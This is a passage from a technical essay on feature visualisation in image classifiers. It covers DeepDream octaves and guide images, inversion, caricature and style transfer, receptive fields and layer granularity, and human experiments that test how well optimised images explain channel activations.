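Convolutional layers can process images of any size, so the program does not need to shrink a photograph to 224 × 224 pixels. The notebook's example is a picture of clouds, 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high. At this size, mixed4c has a grid of about 64 × 36 positions, and J is the sum of the squares of roughly 1.2 million activations.

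The random shift suppresses noise that depends on the network's grid, and *Feature Visualization* credits the 2015 work with introducing it. The rescaling in the fifth step lets one step size work for different layers. It also prevents the runaway growth of the two-feature example, because each step changes the colour values by 1.5 on average, however large the activations are, so ten steps can change them by at most 15 on average. Rescaling does not alter the direction of a step, so features with a high gain still grow relative to the others, only more slowly.

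### Octaves

The filters have a fixed size in pixels, so gradient ascent at a single image size draws patterns of roughly one size. TensorFlow lists this as one of three faults of the simple version, along with noise and low resolution. The remedy is to run gradient ascent at several image sizes. These are called octaves by analogy with music, although the ratio between successive sizes is 1.4 rather than 2.

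The notebook first makes three smaller copies of the photograph. For the cloud picture, the four sizes are 373 × 210, 522 × 294, 731 × 411 and 1,024 × 575 pixels. After ten steps on the smallest copy, the program subtracts the untouched copy from the result. What remains is the detail that optimisation added. The program enlarges this detail, adds it to the next copy of the photograph, and takes ten more steps. In symbols, the starting image at octave k is

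start_k = O_k + enlarge(result_(k−1) − O_(k−1))

where O_k is the original photograph at that size. A pattern 100 pixels wide in the smallest octave ends up about 274 pixels wide, and the later octaves add smaller patterns on top of it. The whole run takes only 40 gradient steps.

Because of the subtraction, the program enlarges only the added patterns and takes the photograph's detail from the original at every size, which keeps the photograph sharp. If it enlarged the whole working image each time, the final picture would contain a blurred version of the 373 × 210 copy.

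fchollet (2016), in *Deep Dream*, an example for the Keras library, restores the detail in a slightly different way. The program enlarges the working image, runs gradient ascent, and then adds the difference between the original at the current size and an enlarged copy of the smaller original. Because this comes after the gradient steps, the finest detail of the photograph never affects the dream at that size. The TensorFlow tutorial restores nothing. It starts from a reduced photograph and enlarges the working image repeatedly, so some of the original detail is gone for good.

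The Keras program uses the squared objective on four layers of InceptionV3, with larger weights for the deeper ones, and prints its value at every step. During the first octave the value rose from 0.45 to 5.69. It fell to 1.11 when the image was enlarged by a factor of 1.4, then climbed to 8.30. The drop probably occurred because enlargement blurs the new patterns and makes them fit the filters less well. Later octaves therefore have to raise the layers' activations again as well as sharpen the existing patterns.

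Large images can exhaust a computer's memory because backpropagation needs the activations of every layer it passes through. TensorFlow avoids this by calculating the gradient separately for square tiles 512 pixels wide. It randomly shifts the image before each calculation to move the tile boundaries, so seams do not build up in one place.

### Noise, zooming and guide images

Random noise can replace the photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the resulting images as purely the product of the network. That is fair for the content, although the shifts, the octaves and the choice of layer also shape the picture. With the squared objective, the initial noise determines which neurons start with slightly higher activations, and differences in gain then have a large effect. The resulting image is therefore a sample of what the layer amplifies easily rather than a balanced inventory of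 its features.

The zoom loop repeatedly runs the program on its own output. After each complete run, the notebook crops the image to the central 95% of its width and height and enlarges the crop to full size for the next run. The default is 100 frames. After 100 zooms, the visible area corresponds to about 6 of the original picture's 1,024 columns, so the starting photograph no longer matters. According to the notebook, some patterns appear more often than others and may have basins of attraction, meaning that many different starting images lead to them. Based on the two-feature example, we would expect this of features with a high gain.

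A guide image gives the user more control. The notebook runs a second picture, in this case of flowers, through the network and stores its activations in mixed3b. The objective for the first picture is then

J_guide = Σ over positions i of max over positions j of (a_i · b_j)

Here a_i is the list of activations at position i of the changing image, and b_j is the list at position j of the guide. For each a_i, the program finds the b_j that gives the largest dot product with it and uses that b_j as the gradient at position i. A patch of cloud that resembles a petal more than a stem becomes more like a petal.

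The dot product increases with the size of the activations as well as their similarity, so the "best match" may not be the most similar part of the guide. Suppose the activations at some position are (3, 1), and the guide contains both (3, 1) and (4, 0). The dot product is 10 with (3, 1) and 12 with (4, 0), so the program picks (4, 0) over the identical list. Strongly active parts of the guide can therefore have more influence than weakly active parts that fit better. Dividing each b_j by its length would remove this preference.

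*Feature Visualization II* instead steers the dream with an output class, by adding the gradient of the class score to the gradient of the layer. This produced only noise until the program also blurred the image slightly every five or ten steps. With GoogLeNet's layer 4c and the class "bubble", the result contained bubbles along with a house and some animals, so the layer objective still added other patterns.

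### Other objectives for a whole layer

Inversion, caricature and style transfer also use all the activations of a layer, and the same optimisation can produce all three. They differ in the gradient backpropagated from the layer. In the table, which omits constant factors, a is a neuron's activation for the current image, a₀ is its activation for a reference image, and G and A are the Gram matrices of the current and reference images.

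| Objective | Number sent back from a neuron in channel z | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDream | a | What does the layer amplify when its own response guides the changes? |
| Inversion | a₀ − a | How much of the reference picture can the layer's activations recover? |
| Caricature | a₀ | What does the layer detect in the reference picture? |
| Style transfer | Σ over channels j of (A_zj − G_zj) · a_j, at the same position | What does an image look like if it has the same mix of features in a different arrangement? |

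### Inversion

Inversion starts from noise and looks for an image with the same activations as a given photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λ · R(x)

where Φ gives the layer's activations, x₀ is the photograph, and R penalises extreme and noisy pixel values. Since the search starts from noise, any likeness to the photograph must come from the activations and the penalty. If two images have the same activations in a layer, no later layer can distinguish them, so differences between several reconstructions show what the layer has discarded.

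In tests on every layer of an AlexNet with 100 photographs, the average reconstruction error ranged from 8.5% to 25.7% of the typical distance between the activations of two photographs, with the penalty chosen separately for different depths. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers still looked like the photograph, although they became fuzzier with depth. In the last few layers, which have no spatial grid, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph contained several copies of the bird and its parts, in different places and sizes.

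The last layer had the lowest error, 8.5%, although its pictures were among the least faithful. The error measures the distance between activations, not images, so when a layer has discarded the positions of objects, a low error is little evidence that the reconstruction puts them in the right places. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the penalty R, the activations still matched closely but the images hardly resembled photographs. The activations alone therefore do not determine a natural picture, and part of a reconstruction's realism comes from R.

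Inversion also works for a chosen group of neurons if the error is measured only on that group. The early layers of this AlexNet contain two sets of channels with no connections between them. Reconstructions from one set showed mainly blurred colour, and those from the other mainly fine differences in brightness. The training did not explicitly require this division. Optimising an image for each channel might reveal the same preference, but inversion shows how much of an actual photograph can be recovered from each group.

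Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to perform the inversion. It recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. But as with the learned priors described earlier, some of what appears in these pictures may come from the second network.

### Caricature

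A caricature exaggerates whatever the layer detected in a particular photograph. In a longer paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, start from the photograph itself and maximise

Φ(x) · max(0, Φ(x₀)) / ‖max(0, Φ(x₀))‖²

Caricatures are presented as inspired by *Inceptionism*, and their first step is the same as DeepDream's. Before the image changes, its activations are the photograph's activations, so both methods backpropagate the same values, apart from a constant factor. As the image changes, DeepDream updates the weights on the activations, while a caricature keeps the weights from the photograph.

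In the two-feature example, ignoring the constant factor, ten steps of caricature turn activations of 3 and 1 into 6 and 2 when the gains are equal. When the second neuron has twice the gain, they become 6 and 5, compared with 7.8 and 28.9 for DeepDream. A caricature is therefore better for finding out what a layer detects in a photograph, because a feature that was weak there doesn't gain weight as it grows. A caricature can still add objects that weren't in the photograph. When the photograph showed a fox, caricatures from the last layers of one network had several extra fox heads in the background.

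Caricature also connects inversion to DeepDream. Expanding the square gives

½ · ‖a − a₀‖² = ½ · ‖a‖² − a · a₀ + ½ · ‖a₀‖²

where a and a₀ now stand for all the activations of the layer. The last term is constant. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising a · a₀, the caricature objective after a ReLU, while keeping ½ · ‖a‖² small, which is the quantity that DeepDream maximises. That penalty makes inversion stop when the activations match, whereas a caricature keeps going.

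As described earlier, a few activations can account for most of the increase in the dot product. The blog post *adv example caricatures* therefore adds the cosine similarity to the dot product. The cosine similarity alone would not exaggerate anything, because the original photograph already has the maximum score of 1.

### Style transfer

To repaint a photograph in the style of a painting, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

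α · ½ · Σ (a − a₀)² + β · Σ over layers l of w_l · E_l

The first is an inversion error, which compares the image with the photograph. The second compares Gram matrices with those of the painting. For a layer with N channels and M positions, it is

E = 1/(4N²M²) · Σ over i, j of (G_ij − A_ij)²

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* used VGG, a 19-layer classifier, and started each image from noise. One layer in the second half of the network supplied the content, and five layers from different depths supplied the style with equal weights. The ratio of the content weight α to the style weight β was 1 to 1,000 for van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and 1 to 10,000 for paintings by Picasso and Kandinsky. Usually no image matches both the content and the style exactly, so the ratio determines whether the result looks more like the photograph or more like a textured version of the painting. Still,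 one image can come close to both, which is good evidence that content and style can be varied partly independently through the network's activations.

DeepDream uses only the diagonal of the same matrix. Each diagonal entry G_zz is the sum of channel z's squared activations, so the DeepDream objective is half the sum of the diagonal. This objective has no target value, whereas style transfer sets a target for every entry and can therefore reduce an activation that is too high as well as raise one that is too low.

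The Gram matrix might seem an arbitrary way to measure style. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, proved that matching it is equivalent to matching distributions of activations under a standard measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let f_k be the list of activations at position k of the new image and s_k the list at position k of the painting. The squared difference between the two matrices is then

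Σ over k, l of [(f_k · f_l)² + (s_k · s_l)² − 2 · (f_k · s_l)²]

if the two images have the same number of positions. The sum compares every position in one image with every position in the other, which is why the method can copy brushstrokes without copying the composition. The match is looser than the word "distribution" suggests, because this version of the measure compares only the average products of pairs of activations. Two paintings with the same averages would count as having the same style, even if one had a few very strong brushstrokes and the other had many moderate ones.

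## What whole-layer images show about the granularity of features

A DeepDream image depends heavily on which layer the user picks. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that enhancing a low layer tends to produce strokes or simple ornament-like patterns, because low layers are sensitive to edges and their orientations. Enhancing a higher layer tends to produce complex features or even whole objects. They concluded that the technique gives "a qualitative sense of the level of abstraction that a particular layer has achieved".

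The claim is modest and rests on only a few pictures: a photograph of antelopes covered in strokes, a Seurat painting with several kinds of pattern, and clouds full of animals. The post began by describing what each depth was expected to detect, from edges and corners through doors and leaves to buildings and trees, so the pictures illustrated this view more than they tested it.

The granularity, or level of abstraction, of a feature can refer to its size (how much of the image the pattern covers), its complexity (how much structure the pattern has) or its specificity (how narrow a range of things excites the feature). A clear sky is large but simple, while an insect's leg is small but complex. A detector for one exact shade of green would be simple and very specific.

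Size is the easiest of these to read from an image, although it depends on more than the layer. An image gives a rough minimum for complexity. If optimisation turns noise into dogs' faces, some features in the layer probably respond to the arrangement of eyes and snout, but an image full of stripes does not rule out such features. A single image cannot show how specific a feature is, because that depends on everything that fails to excite the feature. For example, a picture of a Labrador could come from a feature for Labradors, for dogs or for fur.

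### From textures to collages in GoogLeNet

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows optimised images for the channels of every layer from mixed3a to mixed5b. These are better evidence about the granularity of features than whole-layer images because every channel has its own image, even if it responds only weakly to photographs.

| Layer | Examples | General character |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | | Small textures |
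| mixed3b | | More complex textures, still very local |
| mixed4a | Bookshelves, dog eyes, birds | The first parts of objects |
| mixed4b | Billiard balls, trees, architecture | Parts of objects, some with their surroundings |
| mixed4c | Wheels, palm trees, houses | Complex objects |
| mixed4d | Dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes | Particular kinds of animal part, and some unrelated mixtures |
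| mixed4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros | Particular species, and complex textures |
| mixed5a | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights | Specific subjects, harder to recognise |
| mixed5b | | Mostly "nonsensical collages" |

Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* summarises the sequence as edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. In the appendix, these stages overlap. Mixed4e still has texture detectors, for things such as bread and cauliflower, well after objects first appear. The images also stop becoming clearer near the end of the network. The network calculates its category scores from mixed5b, yet the channels there no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. If abstraction were judged by how recognisable the objects are, mixed5b would rank below mixed4c. The channels may mix too many features, or optimisation may work badly at that depth, and the images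 alone are not enough to tell which.

### The same progression in other networks

Zhu and Cangelosi looked for this sequence in newer networks, also with channel images. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network with about 4.2 million weights, the first three pointwise layers gave edges, gradients and fine textures. Layers 5 to 8 gave honeycombs, grids, checkerboards and spirals, and layers 9 to 12 gave fur, eyes, flower-like arrangements and animal-like forms. ResNet50V2, which has about 25.6 million weights, showed a similar progression, with more coherent shapes and more distinct parts of objects in its deeper layers.

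Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the repetitive tiling in the honeycombs and checkerboards may help the network recognise things at different sizes and in different poses. But averaging over a channel's positions can turn a single spot into stripes, as it did in the ring of eight pixels, so some of the tiling may come from the objective.

Zhu and Cangelosi also visualised the first five layers of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. Layers 1 and 2 gave dots, lines and stripes, layers 3 and 4 gave more structured groupings, and layer 5 gave complex patterns organised across the whole image. They take this as support for the view that transformers form rich, holistic features earlier than convolutional networks do. The evidence is weak, because the later images are hard to recognise and the comparison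 relies on the researchers' own descriptions, without raters or a numerical measure. They also see a trend towards more abstract features in larger models, but ViT-B/16 is both their largest network and their only transformer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

### Receptive fields

Patterns could grow with depth simply because neurons in deeper layers can respond to larger patches. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of the receptive field as

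r = 1 + Σ over l of (k_l − 1) · (s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1))

where k_l is the width of the filter or pooling window at stage l, and s_l is its stride. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring inputs to that stage. Where a network has parallel paths with aligned centres, as GoogLeNet does, the largest path determines the receptive field. The table follows the path through the 5 × 5 filters and leaves out the 1 × 1 filters, which add nothing.

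| Stage | Width k | Input spacing in pixels | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Second convolution | 3 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| mixed3a | 5 | 8 | 32 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 5 | 8 | 32 | 91 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 8 | 16 | 107 |
| mixed4a | 5 | 16 | 64 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 5 | 16 | 64 | 235 |

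For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, a neuron in mixed3a can respond to at most 7% of the image's area. The share is 17% in mixed3b and 58% in mixed4a, and from mixed4b onwards a receptive field can be wider than the image. The appendix reports a significant increase in complexity at mixed4a, where the receptive field's width nearly doubles, from 91 to 171 pixels. The pooling layer before mixed4a doubles the spacing of the inputs, so a 5 × 5 filter adds 64 pixels instead of 32.

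An untrained GoogLeNet has the same receptive fields as a trained one, so the larger size of patterns in deeper layers is poor evidence of what the network learned. Their complexity is better evidence, because a neuron in mixed4b whose receptive field is wide enough to detect a whole dog could equally have learned to detect a large expanse of green.

These widths are also upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a pixel's influence falls with distance from the centre of the receptive field, roughly as a bell curve, so most of the influence comes from only a fraction of the calculated width. A neuron in mixed4b may depend mainly on a patch much smaller than the image.

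A single layer also contains receptive fields of several sizes. The parallel branches that Szegedy and colleagues designed give mixed3a receptive fields of 27 pixels for 1 × 1 filters, 43 for 3 × 3 filters and 59 for 5 × 5 filters. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) describes such layers by the smallest and largest receptive fields along any path leading to them. By this measure, mixed4e ranges from 43 to 427 pixels and mixed5b from 75 to 715. The short paths could carry fine patterns deep into the network with little further processing. Bozoukov found that similar features in different layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, tend to gather in branches with the same filter size, which suggests that filter size, as well as depth, affects where a feature develops.

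### Image scale

Receptive fields have a fixed size in pixels, while objects in photographs vary in size. A mixed4b receptive field covers the full width of a 224-pixel image but only 23% of the width of the 1,024-pixel picture of clouds in Google's notebook. The same layer can therefore produce one large animal in a small picture and many small ones in a large picture.

Octaves, the series of image sizes that DeepDream works through, make the comparison even less clear. In the notebook, a 59-pixel pattern from mixed3a that forms at the smallest size ends up about 162 pixels wide, almost as wide as a mixed4a receptive field at the final size (171 pixels). Octaves can also create structure that no single neuron detects. If one octave produces a dark oval and a later one adds an eye inside it, the result looks like a more complex object than either pattern.

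TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial uses five octaves, each 1.3 times larger than the one before, which spread the sizes of the patterns over a range of nearly 3 to 1. That makes the picture more interesting but the layers harder to compare, so a comparison should use a single image size and the same number of steps for each layer.

### The photograph and the training data

The starting image affects which objects appear. Mordvintsev and colleagues observed that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear among leaves. A photograph with a clear horizon may therefore make a layer seem especially responsive to tall structures. Running every layer on the same photograph keeps this influence roughly equal, but that photograph could still suit some layers better than others. Using several photographs and several noise samples would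 be a better test.

The training data affect what appears even when the image starts as noise. The clouds filled with animals because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. A GoogLeNet trained on Places205, which contains photographs of 205 kinds of scene, instead turned noise into architecture. The two networks have the same layers and receptive fields, so the difference in content is not evidence about the effect of depth. Content can still affect how coarse the images look, since a building made of repeated arches and windows may seem finer-grained than a single animal.

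Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and continued its training on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 channels kept the concept they had matched best before. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. Two dog detectors became detectors of horses and cows, and a detector of white dogs became a detector of waterfalls. Naming a feature after an object can therefore overstate how complex the feature is. The white-dog detector may have relied largely on colour or texture that white dogs share with waterfalls.

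The training task also affects how abstract the features at a given depth are, even in networks with the same architecture. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles or adding colour to grey photographs. The last convolutional layers of these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network trained to add colour had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour.

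### The most active features

A whole-layer image also represents the layer's features unequally, because the DeepDream gradient weights each neuron by its current activation. If a layer has 90 texture channels with activations of 1 and 10 object channels with activations of 10, all at one position, the squared activations add up to 90 for the textures and 1,000 for the objects. The object channels make up a tenth of the layer but contribute 92% of the objective, and if they also have a high gain, their share keeps growing.

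A reader would then conclude from the image that this is an object layer, although nine in ten of its channels detect textures. If the texture channels had the higher activations, a layer made up mostly of object detectors could look like a texture layer. This kind of error could plausibly occur in GoogLeNet's mixed4e, which has a mixture of animals and textures. Dividing each channel's activation by its typical value on photographs would reduce the problem, but the image would no longer show which features respond most strongly.

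### Counting detectors by layer

The best check on the whole-layer images is a measure that does not use them. Zhou and colleagues used descriptions of every channel in an AlexNet trained on Places205. Three people had described each channel after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other raters had then judged whether the best description was valid. Sorting the valid descriptions by type gives the following counts.

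| Type of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable channels | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

The trend is consistent with the 2015 claim. Colour and texture detectors fall from 96% of the interpretable channels in conv1 to 18% in conv5, while object detectors rise from 4% to 59%. But the layers in between mix levels of abstraction. Conv3 has 109 object detectors and 108 colour or texture detectors, so describing it as a layer of either kind would leave out more than half of its interpretable channels. Even conv5 has 35 channels for colours and textures.

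The automatic labels from Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced, show the same trend but are less reliable near the input. Raters accepted 37% of these labels in conv1 and 71% in conv5, compared with 82% and 91% of the descriptions written by people. One reason is that the Broden dataset has too few colour and texture labels to describe what most conv1 channels detect. Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to GoogLeNet, VGG and a 152-layer ResNet and found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers, so the result does not depend on one architecture.

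### Networks without limited receptive fields

All of those networks are convolutional, which leaves open the possibility that small receptive fields force the early layers to be simple. Transformers offer a way to test this. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled neurons in four vision transformers, each with 12 blocks of 768 neurons, and in a ResNet-50. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, has three main steps:

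1. Use CLIP to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images.
2. Record every neuron's activation for the same images.
3. Label each neuron with the word that best fits the images that activate it most.

The researchers discarded labels that scored below the average for their layer and sorted the rest into categories. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of every transformer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. ResNet-50 had the same overall sequence, with more textures in the middle. The progression from simple to complex therefore does not require a restricted view of the image, although a transformer may still learn to rely mainly on nearby patches in its early layers.

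This study also offers some evidence on specificity. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas a label in the late layers usually applied to only one or two neurons. The number of different labels roughly doubled from early to late layers. Part of this increase may come from the vocabulary, since the labels included 449 words for objects and machines but only 45 for colours. Two neurons that respond to slightly different greens could easily share a label, while two that respond to different instruments would not.

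Dorszewski and colleagues separately used a model trained on human judgements to score the visual complexity of each neuron's top five images. Average complexity rose with depth in most of the networks. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last layer. Some of the top images in the middle layers were apparently chosen for their colour, while others showed animals or landscapes. These findings cast doubt on Zhu and Cangelosi's suggestion that transformers reach holistic features early, although the two studies use different evidence and do not cover exactly the same models.

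### Simple features in deep layers

The labels describe what people recognise, which may not match what a network has to calculate. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured complexity by how early a feature becomes available in the network. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to extract 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, about five times as many as it has channels. For each feature z, they then tried to predict its value from the activations of each earlier layer with a linear probe. If z has a variance of 1, its complexity is

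K = 1 − (1/n) · Σ over l of R²_l

where n is the number of layers and R²_l is the share of the variation in z that the probe on layer l can explain. Suppose a network has four layers, and a colour feature has R² values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Its complexity is 0.1. A whisker feature with values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 has a complexity of 0.7, because most of the information becomes available only near the end.

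The researchers grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. Detectors for sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks were among the simplest. Features related to people and trademarks were in the middle, and ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. This ranking supports the distinction between size and complexity, because a whisker covers far fewer pixels than the sky. The researchers used optimised images to identify the clusters, but the complexity scores do not depend on them.

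It is surprising to find curves in the complex group, because GoogLeNet has curve detectors as early as mixed3b. The late features in ResNet-50 may respond to more specific curves than those detectors. The measure can also overstate complexity, since a layer may contain the necessary information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

All 10,000 features come from the same layer, so the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 spans almost the whole range from colours to insect legs. Fel and colleagues traced this to residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

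f_(l+1) = f_l + g_l(f_l)

Here f_l is the input to the block and g_l is the calculation inside it. The first term lets a feature pass through the block unchanged. For the 100 simplest features, this term carried nearly all the information after the third block. The 100 most complex features developed gradually through both terms. GoogLeNet has no residual connections, but its 1 × 1 branches could carry simple features forward in a similar way, which may be why mixed4e still has texture detectors.

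On average, these simple features contributed more to the class scores than complex features did, although removing the most complex features still reduced the network's performance. During training, the most important features became readable from earlier layers. A dream from a late layer that shows only animals could therefore miss simple features that the network relies on heavily.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares whole layers without labelling individual neurons. It takes 900 images from nine groups, each with similar values for one low-level feature, and finds each image's nearest neighbours in a layer's activations. In the early layers of every model tested, more than 48% of the neighbours shared at least one low-level category with the image. A supervised vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, relied on these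 categories less in their late layers. DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer trained to predict pixels, remained strongly sensitive to them until late in the network. In iGPT's middle layer, the share of neighbours with a common category rose to 51%.

In one late-layer comparison, the neighbours from DINOv2 and iGPT all had outdoor backgrounds, mostly green grass of similar texture. The neighbours from ConvNeXt also included logs and wooden floorboards. Dorszewski and colleagues found an unusually high proportion of late DINOv2 neurons for animals, plants and other natural things, so DINOv2 apparently combines specific object features with a strong sensitivity to colour and texture.

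## How well the images predict what a network responds to

Several groups of researchers have tested whether pictures of what excites a channel help people predict how the channel responds to ordinary photographs, using volunteers and paid crowd workers. The pictures did help, but usually less than a few well-chosen photographs did.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a particular GoogLeNet channel very strongly and one that produced one of the channel's lowest activations. Participants had to pick the strongly activating photograph using 18 reference images, nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The references were either other photographs or images optimised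 for the channel objective with the 2017 recipe.

The ten people in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without any references, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. If people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

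In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. It fell to 64% and 73% when the reference was a single picture with a high activation. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Scores were slightly but not significantly higher for channels chosen for their clear images than for random ones, so publishing the most attractive pictures is probably not the main problem.

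Borowski and colleagues argue that it is fair to test both kinds of reference on photographs, because the method is meant to explain how a network responds to natural images. A more serious objection is that people can pass this test without knowing what causes the activation. If a channel's top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, another such photograph will be the right answer whether the channel detects dogs or balls. Optimised images are supposed to be better at separating the two, but this test does not measure that ability.

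### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that does depend on what causes the activation. They took a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel detects dogs' heads, for example, should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

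Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference:

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The groups with references did significantly better than the group without, but the kind of reference made no significant difference. Two of the researchers also took the test and were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would have been right 63% of the time, and choosing the copy whose covered patch has less pixel variation would have done equally well. Optimised images therefore added about four percentage points to what a person could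 achieve with either rule and no knowledge of the channel.

The square may be too large for a precise test. It covers 16% of a 224 × 224 picture, enough to hide an eye, an ear and a snout together, so knowing which of them matters doesn't help on the test. It is also poorly suited to channels that detect a texture filling the photograph, because covering any one patch should change their average activation only a little. Accuracy did tend to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The result still counts against the claim that optimised images are especially good at showing causes, because photographs did just as well on a test designed to reveal that advantage.

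### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

The 2017 recipe was developed on GoogLeNet, and a more modern network might have clearer features. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures from the web. The researchers tested 767 units, mostly channels, and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

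No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network, and optimised images were always less helpful. Accuracy with optimised images seemed to be lower for networks that were better classifiers. Optimised images were much more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, presumably because such a network responds less to meaningless fine patterns. Photographs were still far more helpful for both.

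The original test used the photographs with the highest and lowest activations in all of ImageNet. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers replaced these with slightly less extreme ones, using the 99th percentile for the exciting photograph. People's accuracy with optimised images dropped almost to chance, and their accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. The activations had a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, so there is no sign that the most extreme photographs belong to a different kind of response. Optimised images therefore seem to help people recognise the photographs that excite a channel most, but to be of little use for most of the channel's activity.

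### Different routes to the same class

Another way to test an image is to check which neurons it excites throughout the network. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) optimised images for GoogLeNet's class units, the outputs that score each category. They reasoned that if the image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same neurons in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

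For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of pictures, and put the result on a scale:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between a photograph and the optimised image for its class, s_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3, and a cat photograph and the optimised "cat" image at 0.35, the score is (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25. A score of 1 means the optimised image is as close to photographs of its class as they are to one another, and 0 means it is no closer to them than photographs of other classes are.

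The similarity score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet and rose only in the last third. Other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

An optimised image can score poorly even if it shows what the network responds to. Photographs of any two classes share sharp edges, natural colours and backgrounds that an optimised image may lack, which raises s_diff and lowers the score. An image that showed only the cause of a response, without what usually accompanies it, would also lose points. The researchers accept such differences in the early layers, but the differences are harder to excuse in the middle layers, which have detectors for eyes, wheels and other parts that a good class image should contain. The comparison is also weak evidence about images optimised for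 a channel in, say, mixed4a, because it only used images optimised for class units at the very end of the network.

### What a maximum leaves undetermined

The same paper gives a mathematical reason for caution. Let f be a function that takes an image of d numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation scaled to the same range. Suppose feature visualisation works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, as well as those values, f_max and f_min. Someone then has to predict f(x) for a new image x.

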